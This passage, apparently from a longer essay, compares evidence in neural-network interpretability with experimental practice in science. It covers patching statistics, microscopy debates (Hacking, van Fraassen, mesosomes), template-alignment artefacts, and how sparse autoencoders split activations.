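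They did find a measure that separated trained from random weights, namely the variety of tokens that activate a feature. If pᵢ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token i, the measure is the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A feature that responds to a single token has entropy H = 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has H = 3. In the trained models, H rose from layer to layer. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not show the same rise, so most of their features detected only one or a few tokens. High entropy does not by itself show that a feature is abstract. The noise control also had high entropy throughout, because its features responded to no token consistently. A researcher who wants evidence of learned features needs both a good description score and a comparison with controls like these.

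### Averaging five patches

Suppose a researcher patches the same attention head in five sentences like the one about Mary and John and obtains effects of 0.70, 0.55, 0.62, 0.10 and 0.68. (These numbers are invented.) The calculation is the same as for the melting point of lead:

mean = (0.70 + 0.55 + 0.62 + 0.10 + 0.68) / 5 = 0.53

standard error = s/√n = 0.247/√5 ≈ 0.11

The researcher could report an effect of 0.53 ± 0.11, but this would hide the fact that the fourth sentence is an outlier. The other four effects have a mean of 0.64 and a standard deviation of 0.07, so the fourth sentence's effect is about eight standard deviations below their mean.

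An experimenter who found one of five thermometer readings so far from the others would suspect a slip, and the researcher should consider that possibility too. If one of the names in the fourth sentence is two tokens long, every later position shifts by one, and the patch may have gone into the wrong place. That would be a good reason to discard the result, but inconvenience would not. Woodward notes that Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge was so convincing partly because of his claim, apparently not entirely true, that all of his hundreds of oil drops gave whole multiples of the same charge.

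If the patch was in the right place, the 0.10 is accurate and the head did little in that sentence, perhaps because the wording makes the model use a different head to find the name. To test this, the researcher can write twenty more sentences with the same structure as the fourth. If the head's effects in them cluster around 0.10, and patching some other head has a large effect on them but not on the original four, then the network probably has a second mechanism. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found two groups of sentence templates for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, which points to a division of this sort.

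An average of 0.53 would then describe neither mechanism, and it would depend on how many sentences of each type the researcher included. The average is 0.53 with four sentences of the first type for every one of the second, but it would be 0.37 with equal numbers. Averaging suits thermometer readings that scatter independently around one melting point, but the patching effects may not share a single value.

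### What noise means in a network

Woodward describes detecting a phenomenon as picking out a signal from noise, where the noise comes from the many other local causes that affect the data. But a network with fixed weights gives the same result for the same input, apart from rounding. If the researcher ran the five sentences 1,000 times each, the mean would still be 0.53. Treating these runs as 5,000 independent readings would shrink the standard error to about 0.003, but the researcher would know no more than before, because the sample would still contain only five sentences.

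The standard error in this example estimates how much the mean would vary if the researcher drew other sets of five sentences from the same population, so it means little unless someone has defined that population. Whether this variation is noise depends on the research question. The 0.10 is part of the scatter for someone estimating the head's average effect, but it is the result for someone studying how the model handles different wordings.

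Other variation comes from the researcher's methods. Training a sparse autoencoder or searching for a direction usually starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same activations can give different results. This variation is closer to ordinary measurement error, and researchers can estimate it by repeating the procedure with new random seeds.

Researchers can also check how far a result depends on the sample by resampling their data, which requires no new runs of the network. In the invented example, they would repeatedly draw five effects at random from the original five, allowing repeats. About a third of these new samples would leave out the 0.10 and have a mean of around 0.64. About a quarter would include it twice or more and typically have a mean of 0.42 or less. If a circuit search kept only heads with a mean effect above 0.5, it would include this head for some samples and leave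 it out for others. Méloux and colleagues, who regard circuit discovery as a form of statistical estimation, have argued for this reason that researchers should report how much a circuit varies, as well as the circuit itself.

Resampling cannot correct a fault that affects every run in the same way. Joseph Miller and colleagues reported in 2024 that the faithfulness scores of circuits are very sensitive to seemingly minor choices in how researchers disable the rest of the network. Taking more samples would not remove this dependence.

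### Repeating someone else's experiment

Woodward observes that scientists show little interest in copying an experiment exactly and prefer to look for the same phenomenon with better equipment or a different design. This preference makes even more sense in interpretability, where anyone with the code and weights can repeat a run almost exactly, so getting the same result rules out little more than clerical mistakes.

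Wu, Geiger and colleagues ran their own search for the name-position signal, using the same model, sentence-generation method and search method as Makelov and colleagues. In the residual stream, patching along the direction they found made the model choose the other name in 70% of cases, compared with 74.8% in the earlier study. In the feed-forward block, the figures were 4% and 4.2%. The two teams' measurements agree closely, even though the teams disagree about whether there was an illusion. This is an unusually clear case of evidence that does not depend on which side collected it, but the replication is limited because a fault in the shared method could have misled both teams.

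Wu, Geiger and colleagues then used the search to re-examine the S-inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues had identified by path patching. They searched for the position signal in all the heads of one layer together, leaving out a different head each time. Leaving out either of two heads that Wang and colleagues had identified hurt the results most. However, patching either head alone did not change the model's answer, and patching both changed it in less than 20% of cases. The results confirmed that these two heads matter but suggested that others in the layer also contribute.

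Agreement within one team may not show that a result is reliable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a study in which different groups analysed the same brain scans to answer the same question and got different results. Interpretability researchers could easily run the same exercise by giving several teams the same model and prompts.

### How much theory the checks require

A random-weight control requires little theory of the trained network. The researcher only needs to know how to randomise the weights and rerun the analysis, and 20 random copies are enough for p to fall below 0.05, since 1/21 is about 0.048. The researcher must still choose between randomising all the weights, which tests whether training matters at all, and randomising one block, which tests whether that block matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers say which they used.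 Resampling and repetition with new seeds also require little theory, though the researcher must decide which prompts belong together.

Calibrating a method requires a network that is completely understood and the assumption that it resembles the network under study in the ways that matter to the method. Davis could add known argon atoms to the same tank he used to detect neutrinos, but nobody can be sure that circuits are as hard to find in a compiled network as in GPT-2.

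Controlling for confounding requires more knowledge of the network. For the feed-forward block, Makelov and colleagues could calculate from a single set of weights which directions were disconnected. This did not work in the residual stream, where they found no direction that was disconnected from every later component. They therefore counted a direction as connected if the three name movers could read it, which left 192 of the 768 dimensions. This choice relies on Wang and colleagues' account of the circuit. If other heads also read the signal, the test may discard directions that matter.

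Calling the effect in the feed-forward block an illusion requires a still broader assumption. The block might contain two signals about the names that normally cancel, in which case the patch disturbed one and exposed the other. Makelov and colleagues think this implausible because they expect to find such directions in every feed-forward block that lies between two components that communicate, and it would be strange for all these blocks to contain signals that cancel. That argument is reasonable, but it relies on a view of how networks in general are likely to work, which the patching results alone do not establish.

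The hardest claim to establish is that a circuit is complete, with nothing else contributing to the behaviour. Proving this would take something close to a theory of the whole network, since the unknown contribution could be anywhere. The CERN team faced a similar problem with neutrons and settled for an upper limit on the false candidates they produced. Circuit researchers have a rough equivalent. The indirect-object circuit achieved 87% of the full model's score by itself, so everything outside it adds about 13% on balance. But neutrons could only add false candidates, whereas attention heads can raise or lower the score. Because two large contributions outside the circuit could cancel and leave the same 13%, the figure limits only the sum of the outside contributions.

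## Comparison with observation through microscopes

Biologists used microscopes for about two centuries before anyone could explain how they form an image, so the history of microscopy is a good test of how far people can trust an instrument without a full theory of it. Interpretability researchers often compare their work to microscopy. For example, in *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues proposed looking for features and circuits in image classifiers, and modelled their three main claims on three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in the nineteenth century. They pointed out that one of Schwann's claims, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

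A new instrument can start a new field and still show things that aren't there. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about when to believe what a microscope shows, largely in response to Ian Hacking.

### Hacking's reasons for trusting microscopes

In *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, Hacking argues that people need theory to build a microscope but not to use one. They trust what they see partly because they can act on the specimen. A biologist who pushes a fine glass needle into one part of a cell can watch through the microscope as it jerks through the cell wall. When the biologist turns a screw on a plunger visible to the naked eye, fluid comes out of the needle's tip into the cell. Someone who can do this, and who sometimes bursts the cell by mistake, has good reason to think that the cell has the parts that appear in the image.

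Hacking's best-known example is the small dots that an electron microscope shows in blood platelets. Biologists call them dense bodies because they are dense to electrons. The dots might have been artefacts, so Richard Skaer, Hacking's mentor in the laboratory, checked them with a second kind of microscope. He mounted thin slices of platelet on a metal grid with a letter in each square and photographed them in the electron microscope. Then he treated the slices with a fluorescent stain and examined them under a fluorescence microscope, using the letters to find the same piece of the same cell. The dots were in the same places. Skaer had expected to prove that they were artefacts, but he changed his mind within five minutes of looking at the finished pictures. Passing electrons through a specimen has almost nothing in common with making it glow, and Hacking thinks it would be a "preposterous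 coincidence" if both processes kept producing the same false pattern.

In Bogen and Woodward's terms, the pictures were data and the dots inside the platelets, called dense bodies, were a phenomenon. Skaer could establish the phenomenon without knowing what dense bodies were or having a theory to explain them. Hacking also denies that he is inferring the best explanation, because saying that something in the cell is responsible for the dots hardly explains them.

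Hacking bases a separate argument on tiny metal grids. Manufacturers draw a large grid in ink, letter its squares, shrink the drawing photographically and deposit metal on the result. The finished grid is barely visible to the naked eye, but the same letters appear under a dozen kinds of microscope. People made the grid that way, so Hacking concludes that the microscopes show it as it is.

He also appeals to history. In 1873 Ernst Abbe explained that a microscope forms its image partly from light that the specimen has diffracted, or bent aside. Before then, people commonly held a mistaken theory of how the instrument worked, yet much of what they believed about their specimens was right. As late as 1910, English makers who worked largely by trial and error could match the microscopes of Abbe's firm, Zeiss. Physicists first took the field emission microscope's pictures of molecules to be something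 like shadows, and they kept trusting the pictures after deciding that they came from diffraction.

Hacking's account of the period weakens the historical argument. In 1800 the anatomist Xavier Bichat would not allow a microscope in his laboratory, and Hacking thinks this was sensible, because the microscopes of the time mostly showed their own defects. Biologists were still arguing in the 1860s about whether the globules they saw belonged to living tissue. The globules turned out to be artefacts. So before 1873 people were right to trust some images and wrong to trust others. They learned to tell the two kinds apart through better lenses, better dyes and practice, which supports Bogen and Woodward's view that judging data is largely separate from explaining them.

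### Van Fraassen's objection

Bas van Fraassen does not think any of this obliges people to believe in dense bodies. According to his constructive empiricism, science aims at theories that are correct about what people can observe with their unaided senses. A biologist can accept a theory about platelets, and rely on it every day, while remaining agnostic about anything too small to see. In *Constructive Empiricism Now*, van Fraassen (2001) suggests thinking of a microscope as an engine that creates new things to look at, namely images, rather than as a window on a hidden world.

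He compares these images to rainbows. Many people can see and photograph a rainbow, and it always appears at an angle of 42 degrees, but there is no coloured arch in the sky. The reflection of a tree in water is different, because people can also look at the tree and check how the two correspond. Nobody can look at a cell without the microscope, so anyone who takes the image for a picture of a cell has to assume that the image corresponds to the cell.

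Van Fraassen replied to Hacking's examples in 1985, and Kusch (2015) sets out and defends these replies in *Microscopes and the Theory-Ladenness of Experience in Bas van Fraassen's Recent Work*. Van Fraassen argues that the images from two kinds of microscope may agree because people adjusted one kind until its images matched the other's. Microscopes with similar mechanisms may also produce similar images of the same specimen without either image being faithful. He considers the argument about the grid circular, because it assumes that shrinking preserved the pattern, and part of the evidence for that assumption is how the grid looks under a microscope.

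The circularity is real but limited, because people can check the shrinking process with the naked eye while the letters are still legible and need an assumption only for smaller sizes. The replies about agreement are weaker for dense bodies, because adjusting two microscopes to agree on familiar specimens does not determine what they will show in a new one, and the mechanisms in Skaer's case were not similar.

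Other critics have tried to show that people simply see the specimen. Paul Teller points out that someone looking into a microscope does not experience seeing an image. Van Fraassen answers that the experience changes as soon as someone projects the same output onto a wall. Marc Alspector-Kelly argues that what matters is how reliably the image varies with the specimen, and that good instruments meet this standard as well as the eye does. Kusch replies that an agnostic can read the same science as describing how visible preparations relate to visible images. Seager (1995), in *Ground Truth and Virtual Reality*, calls van Fraassen's reply to Hacking "formally correct yet fundamentally unsatisfying".

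Seager's verdict seems fair. Van Fraassen shows that belief in dense bodies is optional, but a biologist still has to distinguish them from artefacts. An agnostic would have to use the same tests as Skaer and would only describe the result differently.

In van Fraassen's contrast between the tree and the cell, an activation is like the cell because nobody can see it. However, a person could compute an activation from the weights with pencil and paper, so people can check a recorded activation against the computation in a way that they cannot check a micrograph against a cell. Features do not allow a similar check, because a researcher who says that a direction represents the Golden Gate Bridge can examine the activations and the text but cannot independently observe what the network represents.

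### Mesosomes

From about 1960 until the early 1980s, many biologists believed that some bacteria contained mesosomes, pouches of membrane inside the cell. Mesosomes were too small to see with a light microscope, so biologists used electron microscopes. These require a vacuum, so the cells needed elaborate preparation. Biologists usually fixed the cells with a chemical, osmium tetroxide, and cut them into extremely thin slices. Some researchers supposed that mesosomes were the bacterial equivalent of mitochondria, the structures that supply larger cells with energy. In another model, a bacterium's DNA was attached to a mesosome, which divided in two and so helped to separate the copies of the DNA.

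In *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'*, Nanninga (2023) recalls how he came to doubt that mesosomes were real. Around 1967 he began to freeze and fracture bacteria, a method that needs no chemical fixing. He eventually concluded that cells prepared this way had no mesosomes, but mesosomes appeared when he treated the cells with osmium tetroxide before freezing. Conference audiences reacted with disbelief and sometimes hostility, and he softened his real opinion in print. Other experiments showed that the fixatives damage membranes directly, and by the mid-1980s microbiologists had concluded that mesosomes were artefacts.

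Philosophers disagree about what the episode shows. In 1993 Nicolas Rasmussen argued that robustness, meaning agreement between independent methods, had failed as a test of what is real. As Sylvia Culp summarises his argument in *Defending Robustness*, microscopists spent 15 years wrongly interpreting images from a variety of preparations as evidence for mesosomes. Culp thinks robustness worked, though slowly, because biologists accepted mesosomes while the evidence for them was more varied than the evidence against, and dropped them when that reversed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* points out that nobody has a way of measuring which of two conflicting bodies of evidence is more robust.

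Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, denies that robustness explains what the biologists did. In his view, they asked which preparation process was reliable and stopped believing in mesosomes when they learned that the fixative produced them. Nanninga's experiment fits Hudson's account better than Culp's. Nanninga changed one step in the preparation, and mesosomes appeared or disappeared depending on that step, which is stronger evidence than a count of the techniques on each side. But the experiment required a second technique that let him examine cells without fixing them.

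Hudson later went further and argued in a book that scientists should rely on their most reliable method and ignore the others. Jacob Stegenga rejects this in *Seeing Things*, his review of the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Suppose one small randomised trial finds that a drug lowers the risk of death by 2%, while ten large studies of a less reliable type find that it raises the risk by 1%. Doctors should surely not ignore the ten studies. Stegenga regards agreement between methods as useful but fallible evidence. He adds that most people who appeal to such agreement want to support a claim about a phenomenon, rather than the data or the methods.

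Images of mesosome-like structures may be good evidence of damage to the cell, even if they are poor evidence for a part of it, provided that researchers compare them with images of untreated cells. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont of the Asian Citrus Psyllid* reports that the structures were frequent in bacteria treated with diaphorin, a compound that inhibits the bacteria's growth, but inconspicuous in untreated bacteria. Similar structures appear in bacteria exposed to antibiotics, which suggests that these substances alter the membrane.

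### Einstein from noise

Researchers can also create an artefact during analysis, even when the instrument has worked correctly. Cryo-electron microscopy produces images of frozen molecules. Researchers use few electrons to avoid damaging the molecules, so each image is mostly noise. To recover a molecule's shape, they often align many images with a template, a guess at that shape, and average them. If the images contain only noise, the average still resembles the template. The usual demonstration uses a photograph of Albert Einstein as the template. A figure in *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM*, an interview with Helen Saibil, shows Einstein's image emerging from 1,000 images of noise.

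A picture with two halves is enough to show how this happens. Suppose that the template is light on the left and dark on the right, and that each image is a pair of random numbers, with higher numbers for lighter halves. The researcher may swap the two halves of an image if this makes it match the template better, which it does whenever the larger number is on the right. Here are four invented images:

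| Image | Left | Right | Left after alignment | Right after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −1.1 | 0.3 | −1.1 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

Without alignment, the noise averages out. Alignment puts the larger number on the left every time, so the average has a light left half and a dark right half, like the template. Averaging more images does not remove this pattern. If the numbers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the left average approaches 1/√π, or about 0.56. With 10,000 images its standard error is about 0.008, so the researcher would have a very precise measurement of a pattern that does not exist. Splitting the images into two sets would not reveal the mistake if the researcher aligned both with the same template, because the two averages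 would agree.

In *Einstein from Noise*, Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2024) analyse the general case, in which researchers shift each image to its best match with the template. Any picture is a sum of waves, and the positions of the waves, or phases, largely determine where the edges and contours fall. Balanov and colleagues prove that the phases of the averaged noise converge to those of the template, with a mean squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/M, where M is the number of images. The strengths of the waves need not converge, so the average resembles the template without reproducing it exactly.

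Even when a molecule is present, its signal may be too faint to correct the bias, and the average may still mostly reflect the template. In *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems*, Yin and Ling (2026) study sets of points rotated to match a template. For a weak signal of strength η, and a template with enough independent dimensions, the average differs from its pure-noise value by an amount of order η². Making a weak signal ten times weaker therefore makes its effect on the average roughly a hundred times smaller.

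The problem has mattered in practice. In 2013 researchers published a structure for an HIV molecule, and in four further papers in the same journal, researchers debated whether the images contained the molecule or only noise. *Structure from Noise* (2025) examines a related bias in particle picking, an earlier step in which software often uses templates to select which parts of a large image to analyse.

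Interpretability researchers also fit directions or matches to their data before they look at the result. Makelov and colleagues' search, for example, could find an effective direction even in a block with random weights. Bali and colleagues matched attention heads across copies of a model by choosing the best of several candidates. The best candidate would have looked somewhat similar even if nothing real recurred, so their scores are most informative when compared with scores for untrained networks.

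Rotations carry a particular risk because Yin and Ling's result concerns the same operation that researchers use to line up features from different networks. If someone rotated the activations of many unrelated networks to match one reference network and averaged them, the average could resemble the reference. This is another reason to test each rotation on activations that weren't used to choose it.

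### Intervening on cells and networks

A researcher who patches an activation has much finer control than a biologist with a glass needle, and can undo the patch. A network built around a known circuit also has an advantage over the metal grid, because anyone can inspect its weights without using the method under test.

Precise interventions do not guarantee correct interpretations. In *A Pragmatist Interpretation and Defense of Entity Realism*, Sidzińska considers the most consequential objection to Hacking's position to be that experimenters can seem to manipulate things that are not real. She replies that people can manipulate a thing without a very precise theory of it. In Makelov and colleagues' small network, patching along the misleading direction manipulated something real, but not the number that normally carried the signal. A successful patch is good evidence that a route to the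 output exists, but weaker evidence for a particular account of what the route does.

Preparing a network for an experiment can also change what researchers find. For example, Zhang and Nanda's peak in the middle layers largely depended on adding noise to a word. Their comparison of noise with swapped words resembles Nanninga's comparison of cells with and without the fixative, but it is less decisive because swapping words is also an intervention with its own effects. Nanninga mentions that frozen yeast cells could resume growing after thawing, which gave biologists some independent evidence that freezing had not destroyed them, but researchers have no equally simple test for an altered prompt.

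In 2025 Anthropic described its methods as a kind of microscope for AI. Its researchers trained a second network, built from features that people could interpret more easily, to stand in for a language model's feed-forward blocks. For a single prompt, they traced which features influenced one another and the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applies the method to a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The traced path ran through features for Texas to the answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features in the original model, it answered "Sacramento".

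This resembles injecting a cell, and it is the strongest part of the comparison, because the original model produced the answer, not its stand-in. The tracing is less like looking through a lens than like ptychography, which Norton describes in *Experience Generalized* (2025). A ptychographic microscope records many overlapping images that look like blurs, and a computer combines them into a clear picture. Norton thinks this is legitimate, since what matters is that a physical process connects the instrument to the specimen and lets people infer the specimen's properties. The physics of light supports that inference in ptychography, whereas Anthropic's method relies on the stand-in computing its results in much the same way as the original, which researchers have to test separately. Anthropic warned that some of the mechanisms it found might be artefacts of its tools, and reported that the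 method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

### How independent are the methods?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, methods can be independent by using different physical processes or by relying on different theoretical assumptions. Skaer's microscopes used different physical processes. Interpretability methods cannot differ much in this way because they all perform arithmetic on the same kinds of chip, so their independence has to come from using different quantities and assumptions.

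A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that a researcher thinks a proposed circuit is as likely to be real as not. Each of two methods detects a real circuit 90% of the time and wrongly reports a spurious one 20% of the time. If both methods report the circuit, then

odds that it is real = P(both report it, if real) / P(both report it, if spurious)

One method alone would give odds of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5 to 1. If the two methods make their mistakes independently, the odds are 0.81/0.04, or about 20 to 1. Suppose instead that they share an assumption that makes both wrong 10% of the time when the circuit is spurious. Each still has an overall false-alarm rate of 20%, but the chance that both are wrong rises from 0.04 to about 0.11, and the odds fall to about 7 to 1. Adding more methods with the same assumption could never raise the odds above 10 to 1, because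 the assumption would still make all of them wrong 10% of the time when the circuit is spurious.

Many pairs of interpretability methods share a good deal:

| Methods that agree | What they share | What their agreement helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Two sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds | Activations, training method and the assumption that features are directions | An accident of the random seed |
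| A sparse autoencoder and a linear probe | Activations and the same assumption | A fault in how the autoencoder learns its dictionary |
| Path patching and a trained search for directions | Activations and often the same prompts | A fault in one way of choosing what to patch |
| Patching a head and calculating its output from the weights | The division of the model into heads | An accident of the chosen prompts |

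The last pair of methods is fairly independent. Wang and colleagues used both on the name movers, and the calculation could easily have contradicted the patching. Olsson and colleagues' evidence on induction heads is another strong combination, because a fault in reading attention patterns would not explain why changing the models' design moved the jump in in-context learning.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) provides a more recent check on induction heads. Its method makes many small random changes to a model's weights and measures how the loss on different tokens varies with them, rather than patching activations or searching them for directions. The resulting maps show the induction circuit forming during training, as earlier work with activations had led researchers to expect. The researchers already knew about the circuit, so the rediscovery was not blind, and their method still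 divides the model into attention heads. But they also found a structure they had not known about, involved in counting spaces, so the method can find things its users don't expect.

Together with the earlier work, this makes induction heads the closest thing in interpretability to Skaer's dense bodies. Such a combination is harder to find for features, because a method that never examines activations can test a feature's supposed function but can't confirm that its direction is the right one.

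## Whether phenomena are found in the data or chosen by the investigator

Researchers who ask whether a feature has the right direction assume there is a right direction to find. Bogen and Woodward assume much the same about phenomena in general. McAllister (1997) rejects this assumption in *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets*. His examples are melting lead and planetary orbits, but his argument centres on splitting data into a pattern and a remainder, which is almost exactly what a sparse autoencoder does.

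### Endless patterns in the same data

McAllister takes Bogen and Woodward to mean that investigators detect a phenomenon by finding a pattern in their data. On that reading, he argues as follows:

1. Any set of data is the sum of a pattern and a remainder, which he calls noise.
2. Investigators can make this split in infinitely many ways. Whatever pattern they propose, the remainder is simply the difference between it and the data.
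3. Bogen and Woodward think that there are relatively few phenomena, so they need a way to say which patterns correspond to phenomena.
4. No property of the patterns does this. Infinitely many patterns in any data are stable, for example, and infinitely many meet any given standard of simplicity.
5. A limit on the size of the remainder would narrow the choice. But a limit of zero leaves only an exact copy of the data, and investigators would have to pick any other limit themselves.
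6. Investigators therefore stipulate which patterns count as phenomena.

Suppose the five invented readings of lead's melting point came in the order shown here. One pattern is constant at the mean of 327.5 degrees, and another rises by 0.12 degrees from each reading to the next.

| Reading | Flat pattern | Remainder | Rising pattern | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 327.2 | 327.5 | −0.3 | 327.26 | −0.06 |
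| 327.4 | 327.5 | −0.1 | 327.38 | 0.02 |
| 327.6 | 327.5 | 0.1 | 327.50 | 0.10 |
| 327.6 | 327.5 | 0.1 | 327.62 | −0.02 |
| 327.7 | 327.5 | 0.2 | 327.74 | −0.04 |

Adding the remainders back to either pattern gives the data exactly, and the rising pattern leaves smaller remainders. On McAllister's view, neither pattern counts as the phenomenon more than the other. One scientist may study how constant the melting point is, while another studies how it varies with air pressure or a magnetic field.

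He anticipates several replies. Bogen and Woodward cannot define phenomena as the patterns that theories explain, because their claim that theories explain phenomena would then be empty. They cannot define phenomena as the causes of certain patterns either, since nobody could tell which patterns those were without already knowing the phenomena. Background beliefs may lead physicists to look for a flat line, but that is a fact about physicists and does not show what is special about the line.

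McAllister thinks the history of astronomy fits his account better. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton described them as curves that depart slightly from ellipses because the planets pull on one another, and these curves fit the data more closely. McAllister thinks that each chose which phenomenon to explain, and that neither identified the real one. He later went further, arguing in *What do patterns in empirical data tell us about the structure of the world?* (McAllister, 2011) that every pattern is evidence of a distinct structure, so the world must contain all possible structures.

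### What interests decide

Woodward replied in 2011 that interests influence which question investigators ask but do not settle the answer. Somebody has to care about the melting point of lead before anyone measures it. But inferring the melting point from the measurements requires assumptions about error, and these are true or false whatever the investigator wants.

The two patterns in the table show how such assumptions constrain the answer. The twentieth reading should be about 329.5 degrees if the rise continues and about 327.5 if the flat pattern holds. Fifteen more readings would probably settle the matter, and a second sensor could show whether the first one was drifting. McAllister can correctly answer that the larger set will also contain infinitely many patterns, including one that rises five times and then levels off. Still, new readings can contradict a pattern that an investigator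 states in advance, whereas someone who adjusts the pattern after every reading has made no prediction for them to contradict.

His example of air pressure is also weaker than it looks. Lead could have a definite melting point at each pressure. Both scientists would then be right because they would have answered different questions, rather than stipulated what is true.

In *Autonomous patterns and scientific realism*, Brading accepts that all patterns are compatible with the data but denies that all are equally robust. Investigators can reproduce some patterns by repeating the same procedure and can also reach them by other procedures. Brading compares this to Newton's first law, which says that a body moves uniformly unless a force acts on it. Anyone can pick an arbitrary body, declare that it is moving uniformly, and invent forces to account for everything else. But some choices make the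 forces simple and mutual, and that is a substantial fact about the world. Different patterns may still be robust in different contexts and for people with different interests. Robustness can therefore rule out most patterns and leave several, so Brading does not conclude that the world has a single correct description.

This is the most defensible of the three positions because it explains why two investigators can legitimately study different phenomena without implying that they could have chosen anything at all.

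### Phenomena that are not patterns

Apel (2011), in *On the meaning and the epistemological relevance of the notion of a scientific phenomenon*, objects to the premise that phenomena are patterns in data. In 1995 the astronomers Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz reported that the star 51 Pegasi moves alternately towards and away from the Earth. The pattern in their measurements was a regular wave, but they had discovered a planet, whose gravity pulls the star back and forth. A pulsation of the star or spots on its rotating surface could have produced the same wave, so the astronomers had to rule these out. Other methods of detecting the planet would have produced different patterns.

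Apel proposes that a phenomenon is any state of affairs that theories might explain, that could serve as evidence for theories, and that scientists have good enough reasons to accept. Some phenomena are patterns, others are causes of patterns, and some are visible to anyone. On this account, no sharp line separates claims about phenomena from theoretical claims. A planet's existence, for example, could be a hypothesis at first and a phenomenon once the evidence was strong. Apel also thinks that phenomena explain data more often than Bogen and Woodward allow. Lead's stable melting point helps explain why the average of one set of readings was 326.43 degrees rather than 370, though it does not explain any individual reading.

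Bruce Glymour thinks the distinction is unnecessary. As Apel reconstructs his argument, statisticians already distinguish between the properties of a sample and those of the population it comes from, so Bogen and Woodward have only renamed this distinction. Glymour (2000), in *Data and Phenomena: A Distinction Reconsidered*, also disagrees with McAllister, denying that the evidence for theories must be theory-laden in the way McAllister's account implies. Apel replies that Glymour's criticism works only if phenomena are patterns, since a planet is not a statistical property of a population.

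Interpretability has examples of both kinds. The average effect of patching a head over a defined population of prompts is a population statistic, and Glymour's vocabulary is adequate to describe it. A circuit is more like the planet, because researchers propose it as the cause of a pattern in their patching results and must rule out other causes. Features are harder to classify. Researchers hope that a feature is a cause, something the network represents and uses, but a sparse autoencoder initially gives them only a way to divide activations into parts.

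### The split that a sparse autoencoder makes

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation x as

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b + e

Each d is a direction from the learned dictionary, and each f is a code, a nonnegative number that gives the strength of that direction in this activation. The vector b is a constant, and e is the error, the part the autoencoder does not reproduce. In McAllister's terms, e is the remainder and the rest of the sum is the pattern.

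Training adjusts the directions and the rule that computes the codes. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the quantity that training tries to minimise. In one common version it is

loss = ‖e‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared length of the error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which trains the autoencoder to use few codes for each activation. A researcher chooses λ before training, and a higher value makes the codes sparser but leaves more error. This gives λ much the same role as the limit on noise that McAllister says investigators must stipulate.

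Suppose that an activation has just two entries, (3, 4), and that b is zero. If the dictionary contains the two axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the codes are 3 and 4:

3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) = (3, 4)

The penalty, before multiplying by λ, is 3 + 4 = 7. If the dictionary contains the single direction (0.6, 0.8) instead, one code is enough:

5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)

The penalty is now 5. Both descriptions fit the activation without error, so the preference for the single direction comes entirely from the penalty.

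It also depends on a rule that every direction must have length 1. Without this rule, the direction (30, 40) with a code of 0.1 would describe the same activation with a penalty of only 0.1. Leask and colleagues note that training could otherwise shrink the penalty indefinitely by making the directions longer. The rule is sensible, but it is another choice by the investigator rather than something found in the activations.

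The example shows a kind of freedom that McAllister does not emphasise. He is mainly concerned with where the pattern stops and the noise begins. Here the two descriptions separate pattern from noise in exactly the same way, but divide the pattern into different parts.

With more inputs, the penalty can favour combinations over simpler parts. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six directions, one for each colour and shape, needs two codes to describe a blue square, while a dictionary of nine, one for each combination, needs only one. If each colour and shape has strength 1 and the six directions are at right angles, the penalty for any coloured shape is 2 with the small dictionary and √2 (about 1.41) with the large one. Training would therefore favour a "blue square" direction even if the network always handled colour and shape separately.

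Many recent autoencoders replace the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest codes and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, the single direction again reproduces (3, 4) exactly, while the axes can at best keep the 4, leaving a squared error of 9. With k = 2, the two descriptions do equally well. Whether the single direction does better therefore depends on k, which the researcher chooses in place of λ.

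### Different seeds

These examples show that an autoencoder could divide the same activations in different ways, but not how often this happens in practice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that set their starting weights. They then paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall.

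Paulo and Belrose measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. An autoencoder has two directions for each feature, one for computing the code and one for rebuilding the activation. Two features counted as shared only if both directions gave the same pairing and both cosines were at least 0.7. On this test, two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each, trained on a layer of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, shared 42% of their features. In Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

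A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, which is a loose standard for a match in two dimensions. For example, the direction (0.6, 0.8) would match the axis (0, 1), since their cosine is 0.8. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, however, two random directions almost always have a cosine close to 0, so a match at 0.7 is very unlikely to occur by chance.

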